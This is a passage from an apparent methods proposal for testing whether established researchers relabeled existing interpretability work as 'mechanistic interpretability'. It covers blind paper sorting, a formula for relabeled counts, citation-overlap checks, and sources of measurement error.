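The researchers would first choose one definition and apply it to every year. The broad technical definition, any study of a model's internals, would suit the purpose. The written criteria in the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) show what to specify and what to avoid. They include circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, and exclude methods that treat the model as a black box. But they also list "mechanistic interpretability" itself as an accepted method, so the label could help a paper qualify. They also leave out older work that the reviewers consider outdated, which would undercount research from the early years.

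Next, researchers testing for relabeling would collect papers with a wide search and sort them without seeing the label. For their survey, Calderon and Reichart started with 14,676 papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, sorted them with a language model and checked 100 by hand. Researchers could do the same to test for relabeling, after deleting the word "mechanistic", the authors' names and any sentence about motivation. Sorting by the methods section would be better than sorting by the abstract, which is easier to reword.

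With the label restored, the researchers could calculate the adoption rate for each year. They would then separate established groups from newcomers. A group would count as established if its senior author had published on the subject before 2021, when the label had hardly spread. Under this rule, a new student who writes the lab's usual probing paper would be counted with the lab.

Let M_E be the number of papers by established groups in the later year, and let a_E1 and a_E2 be the share of such groups' papers that used the label in the earlier and later years. The number of labelled papers that come from wider use of the label within established groups is

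R = (a_E2 − a_E1) × M_E.

In the invented example near the start, established researchers wrote 200 of the later year's 400 papers and used the label in 10% of them, the same rate as before, so R is zero. If they had used it in 40%, R would be (0.4 − 0.1) × 200 = 60, even with the same yearly totals.

R is a maximum for relabeling by established groups, because some of them will have changed their methods. The researchers would therefore compare each group's labelled papers with its earlier ones:

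| Authors | Earlier papers on the subject | Method now | Expected references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | None | Any | Mostly recent |
| Method-changers | Yes, without the label | New to the group | Older work plus sources for the new method |
| Renamers | Yes, without the label | Same as before | Largely the same as before |

The references provide a partly independent check. One measure is the number of works that two papers both cite, divided by the number of different works they cite in total. Two papers with 40 references each, 20 of them shared, cite 60 different works and score 0.33. Reference lists change over time anyway, so this score should be compared with the scores of pairs of unlabelled papers that the same group published equally far apart. Researchers who relabel their work may also add a few citations to please new reviewers, so references in the methods section should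 count for more.

### Data and remaining errors

The labelled papers would come from public lists of conference papers, and authors' earlier work and references could come from Semantic Scholar. Matching people by name would cause mistakes, because a database can merge two people with the same name, which can make a newcomer look established, or split one person's record, which can make a veteran look new.

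Sorting errors matter most when relabeling is rare. If 10 of 100 labelled papers are renamed work and the sorter gets one paper in ten wrong, it would find 9 of the 10 and wrongly add 9 of the other 90. It would then count 18, nearly twice the true number. A language model might also recognize a famous paper and remember its label even after the label is deleted. With so few papers, people could check every one by hand.

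Khanbayov and Kurban found only 27 labelled papers in 2024, compared with 4,605 publications in the synthetic biology study and over two million in the nanotechnology search. A sample of 27 is too small to estimate the rate of relabeling precisely. If the true rate were 30%, the number of renamed papers in the sample could vary from about 4 to 13 by chance alone.

The comparison with nanotechnology is also weak because nanotechnology researchers could appeal to a length in nanometres when they argued about what belonged in the field, while no such measure separates mechanistic work from other interpretability research. And the "nano" vocabulary took about 20 years to spread, whereas "mechanistic interpretability" has been in public use only since 2020.

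Missing forum posts would distort the results most. A chemist's earlier work was usually in journals, which databases index, but much early mechanistic interpretability work appeared only on forums. Someone who posted about circuits on LessWrong in 2021 and first published a conference paper in 2024 would look like a newcomer. The researchers could search forum archives for each author, though some people post under pseudonyms. NLP researchers left a much fuller record, so the test should be better at identifying people who relabeled their work than people who had used the label all along.
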